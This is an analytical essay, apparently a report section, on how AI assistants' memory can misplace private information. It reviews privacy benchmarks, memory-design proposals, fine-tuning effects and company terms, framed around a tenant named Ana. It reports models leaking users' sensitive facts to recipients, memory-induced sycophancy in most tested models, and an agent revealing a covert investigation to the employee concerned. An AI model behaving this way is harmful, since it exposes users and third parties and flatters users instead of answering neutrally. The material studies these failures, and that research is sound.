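A standing rule lets people decide once, when they are calmer, and still applies when they are half asleep or upset. It is closer to specific consent than a single memory switch is. But Fence's rules, like Claude's default against saving health topics, apply to kinds of information regardless of who will receive it, so they would keep Ana's blood pressure out of a useful warning as well as out of the letter.

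Deletion lets people judge an actual entry instead of a category, but they first have to find the entry, and most participants in the Fence study didn't. Deletion may also fail, as it sometimes did when Jarin and colleagues tested ChatGPT. A rule that keeps information out of memory avoids some of these problems if the classifier recognizes the information.

At each of these four moments, Ana would have to decide, perhaps without knowing that her landlord might later read about her health. The agent in Zhang's experiment, which paused on risky messages, asked later, when the recipient and wording were known. Ana could answer that question much more easily, but she would be asked only if the detector flagged the sentence about her blood pressure.

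## Tests of whether models keep information in its proper setting

Ana would need fewer warnings if the model that drafts her letters could tell which facts belong in them. Researchers test this ability with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Typically, they give a model memories about an invented user, have it write to somebody, and check which of them it includes. System-level safeguards would not change the result, just as they would not change Ana's letter.

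### A benchmark built from invented lives

To build *CIMemories* (2025), Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues invented ten adults and gave each a name, an age, an address and three life events, such as a promotion or an affair. A language model then wrote what followed in nine areas of life, including health, money, housing and legal trouble. This produced an average of 147 facts per person, each phrased as a memory.

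The researchers also wrote 49 tasks, each with a recipient. In one the user negotiates a lease with a landlord, and in another the user describes symptoms to emergency room staff. They dropped a task for any person who had nothing to share or nothing to withhold in it, which left about 46 tasks per person.

The researchers used GPT-5 to judge which facts suited which tasks, because each person required nearly 7,000 judgments. GPT-5 answered ten times in each of three roles taken from Westin's privacy surveys: someone who guards privacy strictly, a pragmatist, and someone who hardly cares about privacy. The researchers kept a label only when all the answers agreed. The average task had about 7 facts to share, 84 to withhold, and 56 with no label.

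In the test, a model receives all of one person's memories and is told to write a complete message to the recipient. It writes five versions for each task. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then lists the facts each message reveals, counting only those stated explicitly and in full.

Mireshghallah and colleagues calculate two scores. Violation is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that the model included. The scores need to be read together, because a model could avoid all violations by writing blank messages or reach full completeness by reciting every memory.

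| Model | Violation (lower is better) | Completeness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o leaked the least information but also left out the most of what the tasks required. Qwen-3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, included more of it but leaked over two-thirds of the facts it should have withheld. The researchers see a trade-off between completeness and privacy, but it doesn't hold consistently across models. GPT-5 was almost as complete as Qwen-3 32B with about a third as many violations, and Mistral 7B did badly on both measures.

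Models often kept to the right subject but chose the wrong details within it. In messages to a student aid office, GPT-5 included 82 percent of the financial facts the office needed, but also leaked 14 percent of those it should have withheld. Other messages included facts unrelated to their purpose. One about a lease told the landlord that the state nursing board had suspended the user's license, and another told emergency room staff about a bonus that the user's employer was withholding.

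### How small chances add up

Suppose a model has probability $p$ of revealing a particular fact in any one reply, and the replies are independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ replies reveals it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 5 percent, the chance of at least one leak over five replies is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23 percent. Over 40 replies it is about 87 percent. A leak rate that seems tolerable for one letter can make a leak very likely over a few years of correspondence.

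With one task and one reply, GPT-5 wrongly revealed 0.1 percent of the facts. The figure rose to 9.6 percent over 40 tasks, and to 25.1 percent with five replies to each of those tasks. If every fact had been equally likely to leak, the five replies would have raised 9.6 percent to about 40 percent. The smaller rise means that some facts were much more likely to leak than others.

The 25.1 percent figure is the share of facts that appeared somewhere they shouldn't across about 200 messages, not the chance that a given letter goes wrong. Most people send one version of a letter, so the 9.6 percent figure is closer to normal use.

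Failures also accumulate when an agent handles a series of errands. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 986 sequences of four to eight tasks involving an invented user's mail, calendar and notes. Each sensitive fact has a list, hidden from the model, of the people who may know it. The models completed between 68 and 90 percent of single tasks without a leak, but only 13 to 53 percent of whole sequences. If leaks were independent across tasks, models with those single-task rates would complete about 10 to 51 percent of six-task sequences without a leak, so accumulation explains nearly all of the drop.

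In a smaller pilot, Staab and colleagues ran an agent through 240 tasks and found 87 privacy failures. In 67 of these, the agent did what the user wanted. For example, while scheduling a meeting to dismiss an employee, it revealed a covert investigation to that employee. A manager who only checked that the meeting was on the calendar would have missed the leak.

### Memories that change the answer

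Memory can also distort what an assistant tells its own user. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models for this in February 2026. They wrote 200 requests to test for cross-domain leakage and 200 for memory-induced sycophancy, in which a stored belief or trait leads the model to agree with the user when the question calls for a neutral answer. For example, a model that has stored a user's distrust of index funds might favor picking individual stocks when the user asks how people usually save for retirement. Another 100 requests required a memory to answer well, so a model couldn't do well by ignoring memory altogether.

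The median failure rate was 53 percent for leakage and nearly 98 percent for sycophancy. Individual models varied widely:

| Model | Cross-domain leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 88% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91% | 100% | 12% |

Claude Opus 4.5 used helpful memories almost every time and kept most irrelevant ones out of its answers, so a model can make good use of memory without a high rate of leakage. No model came close to solving sycophancy. When the researchers instead gave models memories from unrelated test cases, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of the original rate, which suggests that the particular memories caused most of it.

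These rates are much higher than ordinary users should expect. A program searched for combinations of memories and requests that made three models fail, and the researchers kept those that also made other models fail. They also gave each model three tries at every request and counted a failure if any reply was wrong. Pulipaka and colleagues concede that they chose the leakage cases to be hard, but consider the sycophancy rates a fair approximation of the risk in real use. Their view of the sycophancy rates is difficult to accept, because the same kind of search produced both sets of cases. The ranking of models is more trustworthy, since human judges ranked eight of them in much the same order.

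### Jokes for the loan officer

Someone who enjoys jokes and emojis in everyday chat probably doesn't want them in a letter to a court clerk. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when a stored preference suits a formal letter. They gave ten invented users five preferences each, on matters such as tone, formatting and nickname, and had ten models write to 39 formal recipients. Human annotators decided which preferences suited each letter and removed the unclear cases.

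Gemini 3 Pro applied 89 percent of the suitable preferences and 86 percent of the unsuitable ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. GPT-5.2 distinguished between them best, applying 87 percent of the suitable preferences and 41 percent of the unsuitable ones. In one letter, a model told a tenant-screening company that the user's rental history was "about as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention". In another, a model greeted a bank's loan officer as "Financial Wizard". All ten models could recite every preference when asked, so the errors came from misjudging when to apply the preferences rather than from failing to recall them.

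A letter like this reveals little sensitive information, and anyone who reads it before sending it will notice the problem. It is still contextual misuse, though partly excusable, because the memory that the user likes a humorous tone included no exceptions and the models applied it literally.

### Secrets and the people allowed to know them

*PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) measures two kinds of mistake an assistant can make, revealing information to someone who shouldn't have it and withholding it from someone who may. (Staab and colleagues later gave their own benchmark the same name.) The benchmark uses four invented communities with 48 members and nearly 32,000 documents, including chats, emails and purchase records. Some of the documents contain secrets, and each secret has a list of people who may know it. For example, a user might have told two friends about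 a surprise party, but not the partner it is for.

The assistant answered messages on the user's behalf and looked up documents at every turn. Another model played an acquaintance who asked about a secret, either directly or indirectly. Across five models, the assistant told a secret to the wrong person in 15.8 percent of conversations. It withheld a secret from someone entitled to hear it in about 36 percent.

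Instructing the assistant to protect secrets lowered these rates to 5.1 and 27.8 percent. But the lookup step still fetched a document containing a secret in about 62 percent of turns with people who weren't allowed to know it, almost exactly as often as before. In those turns, the secret stayed private only if the model left it out of its reply.

The acquaintance in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' experiment got the secret almost as often by talking around it (15.3 percent) as by asking for it (16.3 percent). The researchers conclude that innocent small talk could expose secrets too. That is possible, but the acquaintance was always trying to reach the secret, so the experiment can't establish how often small talk would expose one. The reported rates also understate leakage, because the researchers counted only complete revelations, not hints.

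### Facts that a reply never states

*InferPriv*, an October 2026 benchmark by Huang, Fu and colleagues, tests whether models reveal private information through hints. Suppose a conference organizer asks about meals, and Ana's assistant requests a low-sodium one. The reply doesn't mention her blood pressure, but the organizer could guess that it is high. In another case, an assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies.

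The researchers gave ten invented people 27 ordinary memories each, then added three records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as a health condition, a religion or money trouble. Five models answered routine messages about hotels, travel, meals and scheduling. A separate model read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the person's private characteristics. To correct for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted how often this model named the same fact when the memories contained no sensitive records.

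The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of five replies revealed the fact. The last two columns are for models the researchers told not to overshare.

| Model | Stated | Inferable | Stated, told not to overshare | Inferable, told not to overshare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0% | 16.3% |
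| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

These are the most recent models in any of the benchmarks. With a suitable instruction, three of them almost never stated the sensitive fact, but a reader could still infer it in 16 to 25 percent of cases. Comparing these figures with those from *CIMemories* wouldn't measure how much models have improved, because *CIMemories* gave its 2025 models about five times as many memories and a wider range of tasks.

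The distinction between stating and implying a fact is also less clear than it appears in the table. The researchers counted a fact as stated only if the reply contained a word from a list, such as "diabetic" or "Jewish". A request for a kosher meal therefore counted as a hint, although most readers would take it as close to a statement. A request for a seat near the restroom is more clearly a hint.

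Some of these hints were also meant to help the user. A traveler with diabetes may be glad to have a refrigerator and not care what the hotel concludes. Huang and colleagues answer that the assistant could get the same result and reveal less by asking whether the room has one without mentioning medical supplies.

Keeping the name of a condition out of memory hardly helped. When the researchers deleted the names but kept the rest of the records, GPT-6.1 Sol, told not to overshare, let the reader identify the condition on the first guess in 20.6 percent of cases, down from 21.0 percent. A note that Ana buys a home blood pressure monitor and low-salt soup could therefore reveal as much as her diagnosis.

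Results conflict on whether models make fewer of these mistakes when they reason for longer before writing. Reasoning reduced violations in the one pair of models that Mireshghallah and colleagues compared. In *BenchPreS*, it made models apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable. Pulipaka and colleagues found less leakage in the reasoning version of one model and more in the reasoning version of another. When GPT-6.1 Sol had no privacy instruction, more reasoning cut the rate at which it stated sensitive facts from 18.1 to 4.9 percent, but the rate at which such facts could be inferred fell only from 45.8 to 39.8 percent.

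Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that private information in a model's context can slightly alter the length, formatting and wording of its replies on unrelated subjects. A person would not notice these changes, but a program trained on that model's replies can sometimes detect them.

They tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and the invented people from *CIMemories*, using 15 yes-or-no questions about matters such as health and finances. The trained program detected 64 percent of the facts that were true of a person, but also gave a false alarm in about 32 percent of cases where the fact was absent. At the same low false-alarm rate, the program found 14 percent of the true facts, and a model that judged only what the text said found 8 percent. The program is too unreliable to tell anyone much about Ana from one letter, and her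 landlord doesn't have one. The result matters more for the benchmarks, because a judge that looks only for stated or implied facts will miss this kind of leak.

### How far the scores apply to real people

All the users in these benchmarks are invented, which avoids publishing anyone's real secrets. But the people in *CIMemories* have unusually eventful lives and many more memories: 147 each, compared with an average of 32 for the users with saved memories in Dash and colleagues' study. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added more facts that GPT-5 should withhold, violations rose steadily while completeness stayed the same. An assistant with a typical list of saved entries would therefore probably leak less than the benchmark suggests, though one connected to someone's inbox has far more to draw on and might leak more.

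The benchmarks are also not fully independent. *BenchPreS*, *InferPriv* and the test by Fairoze and colleagues all reuse material from *CIMemories*, so any oddity in its invented people could affect all four.

*CIMemories* uses labels from GPT-5 rather than from the people whose information is at stake. Mireshghallah and colleagues defend this by citing earlier findings that models usually agree with people about what is private or are more cautious. If GPT-5 is more cautious, some of what it labeled as violations wouldn't bother a real user. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and it may have scored well partly because the labels reflect its own opinions about what belongs in a letter. Even if the labels matched public opinion perfectly, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's objection to treating popular preference as a norm would still apply.

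The prompts in *CIMemories* contain every memory and a statement that the memories "should be considered" in writing the response, which encourages the model to use them. The wording came from ChatGPT's own instructions as of September 2025, so it was realistic then, but OpenAI now states that ChatGPT selects relevant context. Selecting context doesn't guarantee safety, as the lookup step in *PrivacyBench* shows, and Gemini's own memory system didn't prevent leaks in Jarin and colleagues' email test.

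Most of these tests grade a message as the model wrote it, without letting the user correct it. That suits an agent that sends messages by itself. For someone like Ana, who sees a draft first, the scores overstate the harm because they count leaks she would catch. She would easily catch a joke to a loan officer or a mention of a suspended nursing license, but she might not notice that a request for less salt reveals something private.

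For Ana, the most important limitation is that these benchmarks leave out ambiguous cases, so a model could get a perfect score on all three and still tell her landlord about her blood pressure. *CIMemories* leaves out about 38 percent of all combinations of fact and task because GPT-5 gave conflicting answers when it played roles with different attitudes to privacy. Ana's blood pressure would probably be among them, since the role that hardly cares about privacy might include it to get the lift repaired sooner. *BenchPreS* also drops cases on which people might disagree, and Pulipaka and colleagues count only memories that are irrelevant to the request.

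## Whether better memory design can solve the problem

System-level safeguards can't distinguish a good use of Ana's blood pressure from a bad one, but a different kind of software might. It could keep private memories out of letters where they don't belong, or learn from people which details belong where. If either approach worked well enough, contextual misuse would be a solvable engineering problem, and Weinberg and colleagues' claim would apply only to the tools they named.

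### Keeping memories apart

Assistants often receive their memories as one unsorted list. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested whether headings would help. A language-model classifier files each memory under exactly one of eleven headings, such as health, housing, employment and finance. The assistant still receives every memory, now sorted. In a more flexible version, the classifier can add up to two headings of its own, such as travel.

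One invented user, whose sister died in a collision with a truck, is a marketing strategist at a shipping company. The user asks for a strategy to "collide with" competitors' market share. Given the unsorted list, a model included a section on safety and called it "especially resonant given your personal connection to road safety". The same model didn't mention this connection when the list had headings.

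The researchers ran seven models on the test cases from *PersistBench*, which Pulipaka and colleagues had chosen to be difficult:

| What the model received | Irrelevant memory affected the reply | Failed to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Fixed headings | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Flexible headings | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Only memories close in meaning to the request | 24.4% | 71.3% |
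| Unsorted list, plus an instruction to ignore memories unless clearly necessary | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Flexible headings, plus the same instruction | 25.4% | 30.7% |

Flexible headings did not make the memory less useful, but they removed less than a sixth of the leakage. Telling models to ignore most memories removed half of the leakage, but the models then missed more of the helpful memories. Filtering by similarity reduced leakage the most but made the memory nearly useless. Sycophancy stayed at about 95 percent with all of the new layouts.

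Headings work poorly when a memory fits more than one of them. In one case the classifier filed a friend's stroke under the user's own health. A note that Ana finds the stairs hard because of her high blood pressure concerns both health and housing. If it were filed under housing, the model would be more likely to put it in the letter. Headings also record only what a memory is about, which is one of the five parameters of contextual integrity, and leave out whom Ana told and why.

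Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, uses the audience instead. Each memory carries a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. Call that group $A$, and call the people present in the current conversation $V$. The software passes the memory to the model only if

$$V \subseteq A$$

which means that everyone present now was also present then. Suppose Ana and two neighbors, Ben and Carla, discuss the lift in a group chat that includes her assistant. The assistant can use what it learned there when Ana and Ben talk alone. But if Ben tells Ana something in a separate chat, the assistant can't use it in the group, because Carla wasn't there. If the software can't establish who is present, it uses only memories marked as public.

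In 79 invented scenarios, every permitted memory reached the model and no forbidden one did. Liu acknowledges that the exclusion of forbidden memories follows from the rule itself. The test therefore checks whether the software applies the rule correctly. It does not check whether people would agree with the rule or find the assistant useful, and Liu did no user study.

The rule is the only one of these designs that directly protects third parties. If a friend emailed Ana about a divorce and the assistant treated the email like a conversation, it could use that information when Ana was alone or writing to that friend, but not when she was writing to anyone else.

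Summaries are harder to handle because one that combines several conversations has no single audience. Liu's system therefore withholds such a summary from everyone except the owner. ChatGPT's background synthesis is one such summary, and OpenAI would have to track the origin of every fact in it before such a rule could work.

### The letter under a strict rule

Ana was alone with the assistant when she mentioned her blood pressure, so $A$ contains only her. She is alone again when she asks for the letter, so $V$ also contains only her, and the rule lets the model read the note. The landlord will see the letter, but he isn't in the conversation. Applied literally, the rule would protect Ana if an agent were chatting with the landlord, but not when the model drafts a letter to him.

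The obvious fix is to count the person Ana is writing to as present. $V$ then contains Ana and the landlord, and because he isn't in $A$, the assistant leaves the note out of the letter. It also leaves out everything else she has told it in private, including which floor she lives on, that she already reported the fault by phone, and which mornings she could let an engineer in. The letter therefore lacks much of what the landlord needs to know. Ana can retype those details in a minute, but someone who types slowly would have to repeat the work that memory was supposed to save.

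The rule would also withhold Ana's blood pressure if she had already told the landlord about it in person, or if she wanted him to know. Liu accepts this overblocking. Even when several people have separately learned the same fact, the system doesn't treat it as shareable with the group, because guessing who knows what would bring back the risk of leaks. A designer could let Ana release a particular memory for a particular letter. That would mean asking for her consent, but she would know who was going to read the letter when she gave it.

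### Teaching a model to judge

The alternative is to let the model see the notes and train it to choose among them. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had language models invent 1,350 situations in which an agent reads someone's files, messages and memories and then writes to somebody. They selected situations in which models leaked. For each situation, at least two of the 599 participants compared a pair of candidate messages, marked whether either leaked something sensitive or left out something necessary, and explained their choice.

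In one situation, an aid worker wants to send a logistics officer a list of households that need extra rations. One message gives names, family sizes and registration numbers. The other adds medical notes about malnourished children and a mother's swollen legs. All three people who judged the pair preferred the shorter message.

The researchers then used these judgments to train three small open models. Each model writes several messages for a situation. A frozen copy of the model reads what people said about the original pair and compares the new messages with each other, and training makes the better-rated kind more likely. Very short messages lose points, so the model can't succeed by writing almost nothing. The table shows results on 200 new situations before and after training:

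| Model | Leaked something | Omitted something necessary | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0% → 40.8% | 49.4% → 51.9% | 18.9% → 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.6% → 41.2% | 41.2% → 48.8% | 13.3% → 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56.1% → 28.6% | 53.4% → 51.2% | 19.1% → 32.6% |

Leaks fell by between a third and a half, while omissions rose in two of the three models. The much larger GPT-5.5, without this training, leaked in 14.5 percent of situations and omitted something in 17.5 percent when told to protect privacy. A more capable model may therefore help more than this training, though the researchers lacked the computing power to try it on a large model.

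They also tried a version with a reward model trained to recognize leaks but not omissions. Nemotron then leaked about as rarely (27.8 percent of the time) but left out something necessary 62.4 percent of the time. How much a model withholds therefore depends partly on which mistakes the reward model is trained to recognize.

The people in that study judged messages written for invented users. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead asked 87 people to compare replies to their own questions, with one reply using memories from their ChatGPT accounts and recent lives and the other using none. When the model was told to use memories where relevant, people preferred the reply with memory 38.7 percent of the time and the one without it 41.9 percent. When the model was encouraged to personalize as much as possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 percent.

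AI judges chose replies with memory more often than users did. Among pairs where users had a clear preference, GPT-5.2 chose the reply with memory 67.2 percent of the time, compared with 45.0 percent for the users. A company that tuned its assistant with a judge like this would probably make the assistant bring up memories too often.

The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to people's choices. In one run, it used 12 features, including how relevant the memories were and whether a reply assumed more about the user than the evidence justified. It correctly predicted 72.8 percent of clear preferences among people whose choices it hadn't seen. Always predicting the reply without memory would have been right 55.0 percent of the time. There may not be much room for improvement, because people's own choices were inconsistent. When ten people repeated some of their judgments three days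 later, they chose the same side for only 73.9 percent of the pairs on which they had expressed a strong preference.

The two most influential features were the number of headings and the length of the reply, so the model partly learned how people like answers to look. Nobody has used the model to train an assistant yet, so it is unknown how much doing so would reduce the assistant's usefulness. The researchers also told participants to leave sensitive information out of their profiles, and every reply was for the user alone. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether such a model would keep a diagnosis out of a letter to someone else.

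### The letter under learned judgment

A model with good judgment could write Ana a better letter than the audience rule allows. It could use her floor number and her earlier phone call, and explain that she finds the stairs difficult without mentioning the diagnosis. The audience rule doesn't let the model use only part of a private note, because the rule admits or excludes whole memories.

The model might send something private. Many people might think that a medical reason belongs in a request for an urgent repair. A model trained on their judgments could include Ana's blood pressure in her letter even though she, unlike most tenants, would want it left out. She also couldn't predict this from the model's earlier letters, because a slightly different request might lead the model to choose differently.

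### How easily further training undoes it

Companies often train models further for particular jobs, so a model's discretion is useful only if it survives that training. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that it sometimes doesn't. They wrote 3,000 office requests, each with two equally effective answers. In one example, a user asks for a reminder about their last appointment, and both assistants share information only with that user. One gives the date, mentions the user's back pain and adds articles about it. The other gives the date and asks whether the user wants anything else.

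They trained six models on the proactive answers, then tested them on 493 unrelated situations from PrivacyLens, a benchmark that measures whether agents share information appropriately. Accuracy fell by an average of 70.2 percent relative to its original level. Training on the cautious answers changed accuracy by less than 1.5 percent. On *CIMemories*, the proactive models' accuracy fell by about 15 percent.

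Ordinary training data caused smaller losses. Two models lost 20 to 24 percent of their PrivacyLens accuracy after training on sympathetic conversations, and 17 to 19 percent after training on customer support. Training on school mathematics had almost no effect. After the first two kinds of training, the models' scores changed by at most 2 percent on a test of whether they would help with harmful tasks, so a company relying on that kind of safety test could miss the damage.

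The repairs helped only partly. Removing the 10 percent of sympathetic conversations that seemed most harmful reduced one model's loss from 24.3 to 14.9 percent. Replacing half of the proactive answers with cautious ones reduced another loss from 98.1 to 65 percent.

These were older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the researchers tested only one kind of training. Tamber and colleagues also criticize PrivacyLens for treating some information as sensitive even when the recipient asked for it, such as a patient's questions for a fertility clinic. If that problem affects the scores in *Privacy Collapse*, some of the apparent leaks were legitimate disclosures. Even so, a provider that relies on a model to withhold private information should retest the model after every round of training.

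Placing up to 256 examples of proactive help in the prompt had no detectable effect, so an assistant that merely reads Ana's memories probably won't become less discreet this way. Systems like Weinberg's are more worrying, because his team fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, one of the models Goel and colleagues tested, on seven months of personal conversation. His model only completed his sentences, so the results don't transfer directly.

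Separate software applies an audience rule before the model reads anything, so further training can't change which notes the model receives. A provider could use a strict rule for the most damaging disclosures and learned judgment for the rest.

### Decisions that better engineering leaves open

A combined system could plausibly make misplaced disclosures much rarer, but somebody would still have to decide how cautious it should be. Suppose the model estimates a probability $p$ that Ana would be glad to see her blood pressure in the letter. Let $b$ be the benefit to her if she would, and $h$ the harm if she wouldn't. Including it is worthwhile on average when

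$$p\,b > (1-p)\,h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{h}{b+h}$$

If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, the model should include the detail only when it is more than 90 percent sure. Better training can improve the estimate of $p$. The harm depends on Ana's situation and what she cares about. A tenant whose lease is about to expire might rate the harm much higher than one with a secure home.

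Developers make this choice even when they don't write it down. For example, the "did neither" score in *PrivacyAlign* counts a leaked diagnosis and a missing date as equal failures.

Designers also choose whose judgments to learn from. In *PrivacyAlign*, pairs of annotators agreed 78 percent of the time about whether a message leaked private information. The annotators all spoke fluent English, and Tamber and colleagues warn that training on their views could neglect people from other backgrounds. They add that privacy norms may be "pluralistic, not just noisy", in which case averaging the answers hides real disagreements.

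Using a model's labels instead wouldn't avoid the choice. When Tamber and colleagues had GPT-5.5 recreate the labels for *CIMemories*, it marked therapy and anxiety scores as information that an applicant explaining uneven grades needed to share with an admissions committee, though many applicants would strongly disagree.

An assistant could try to learn Ana's own norms. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an agent could share in imagined tasks. A system that combined each person's earlier decisions with those of similar people predicted new decisions with 85.1 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 66.9 percent without the person's own history, and adding their decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised it by 10.8 points.

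General facts about a person are a much weaker guide. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine models information about 1,000 real people, such as their experience with AI and their attitudes to privacy, and asked the models to predict their answers to questions about sharing data. The best model matched 40.4 percent of the answers. Most answers were on four- or five-point scales, which are harder to predict than a yes or no. Still, the assistant probably couldn't work out what to put in Ana's letters from a short privacy questionnaire she filled in when she signed up. It would have to learn from her past decisions, and a record of what she hides from whom is itself sensitive.

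### Predicted preference and permission

Wu and colleagues want the assistant to make these decisions for its user. An agent that books a trip may need many pieces of information it couldn't have listed in advance, and stopping to ask about each one would defeat the purpose of having an agent. People also make mistakes when asked, and participants in the study often allowed too much or too little.

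But a correct prediction that Ana would agree is different from her agreeing. If the assistant asks, she can refuse without giving a reason, or change her mind because of something that happened that morning. She may never learn there was a decision to make if the assistant relies on a prediction instead. At 85.1 percent accuracy, it would be wrong about one time in seven, and she would suffer the consequences of a choice she didn't make. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* similarly warns that predicting what someone would prefer doesn't give a provider permission to collect, keep or share their information.

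A defender of learned judgment can reply that people don't consent to each use of what they tell a friend, either. If Ana tells a friend about her blood pressure, the friend might suggest a restaurant with low-salt food or quietly choose a walk without a steep hill. Ana would find it tiresome if the friend asked permission each time. She relies on the friend's discretion, which may be part of why she values the friendship. If people find this acceptable, it seems unreasonable to require an equally discreet assistant to get consent for each use.

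The reply is persuasive about small uses that stay between Ana and the assistant. The assistant needs no more permission to choose a low-salt recipe for her than the friend needs to choose a restaurant. The reply is less persuasive about telling other people. A good friend who wasn't sure whether Ana's landlord knew about her condition would ask Ana before mentioning it, and knowing when to ask is part of the friend's discretion.

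Ana also came to trust her friend gradually, by seeing how the friend treated other confidences. The assistant's memory may have been on by default, and the provider can replace the model overnight with one that behaves differently. If the friend gossips, Ana can find out, complain and stop confiding. She can hold an assistant to account similarly only if it shows her what information it used and lets her correct it.

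The reply also doesn't cover third parties. The friend who emailed Ana about a divorce was relying on her discretion, and may not know that Ana has an assistant.

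## What company terms and the law count as consent

Ana accepted her provider's terms when she opened her account. The provider treats that acceptance, together with settings she may never have opened, as sufficient permission for much of what later happens to her remark about blood pressure. Consent under European law requires more than this, but companies can often use data without consent. American law requires consent even less often.

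### What the settings allow

The four companies' own pages, including OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, give these terms:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | Late October 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 | 2025, except Incognito Chat (May 2026) |
| Memory at the start | No general default given | On by default in Britain | On for personal plans | No default given |
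| Sensitive details | Can enter memory | Can shape replies when Memory is on | Stay out of memory unless the user opts in | Meta doesn't use them to choose ads |
| Temporary chats | Create no memories | Last 72 hours; no training | Last 30 days; no training | Disappear by default |
| Connected accounts | Gmail and other apps can feed memory | User opts in to personalization from some apps | Chats that used linked finance accounts stay out of memory | Activity on Meta's other apps shapes replies |
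| Training on ordinary chats | Yes, unless the user turns it off | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes |
| Chats used to choose ads | Yes, on the Free and Go plans | No | No | Yes, in most regions |

These terms change quickly. In August 2026, memory was off by default for Anthropic's business customers. Anthropic now turns it on by default for each member of most organizations created since October 31.

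Claude's handling of sensitive topics comes closest to asking for specific consent. The first time Claude declines to save something because it is sensitive, it shows a notice offering to include such topics in future. If the user accepts, Claude shows another notice each time it saves one. If the user later changes their mind, Claude deletes the sensitive entries it has saved. Claude never saves some details, such as criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks. Google leaves it to users to start a temporary chat before mentioning anything Gemini shouldn't remember.

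OpenAI's position is less clear. It says on the help page for its yearly recap that ChatGPT's training discourages it from saving health details unless the user asks. But OpenAI warns on its October 2026 memory page that memory can include sensitive information that users share. Both statements can be true if the training doesn't always work, and the donated records did contain health entries.

Google asks for consent at a better moment in one case. On some Pixel phones, Gemini can call a restaurant or shop for its user, and Google promises that Gemini will first confirm what it plans to share. The rule is looser for other tasks, which would include Ana's letter. Google states that for these, Gemini will share "necessary" information with third parties, which can include details the user finds sensitive.

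### Training, human readers and advertising

The legal scholar Théodore Christakis compared the terms and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and summarized the results for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*. All five companies have trained on consumer chats by default since September 2025, when Anthropic reversed its earlier policy. Users can opt out, but with at least two of the providers, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply overrides the opt-out for that whole conversation without warning.

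Some choices are also bundled. A Gemini user who turns off "Keep activity" to stop training also loses the saved chats and, according to Google, the connection to Google Workspace. Someone who just wants to continue yesterday's conversation may therefore leave training on. Another provider keeps chats on its systems for five years instead of 30 days if the user allows training.

All five companies also let human reviewers read some conversations for safety, quality or support. Only Gemini's interface prominently displays a warning not to enter anything users wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Christakis credits Google for its candor, but the warning doesn't help someone like Ana much, since she can't ask about her medicine without mentioning her health.

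Advertising shows how an old agreement can come to cover a new use. In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* advised readers to take OpenAI's stated lack of interest in ads "with a pinch of salt". OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. It can now use past chats and memories to help select ads if ad personalization is on, and Christakis found that it was on by default. A person who left memory on in 2024 to get better answers could not have agreed to that use.

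OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers never see chats or memories, and that no ads appear near conversations about health. So Ana would see no ad beside her question about cold medicine. But the health promise leaves open whether ChatGPT may use a memory of her blood pressure to choose an ad for a different conversation.

Meta has used conversations with its AI to select ads and posts since December 16, 2025. Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees ads for boots. The company excludes health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other topics from ad selection, but the exclusion as worded doesn't cover the posts and videos Meta recommends. Meta told users in advance and pointed them to its ad preferences, but didn't ask them to agree.

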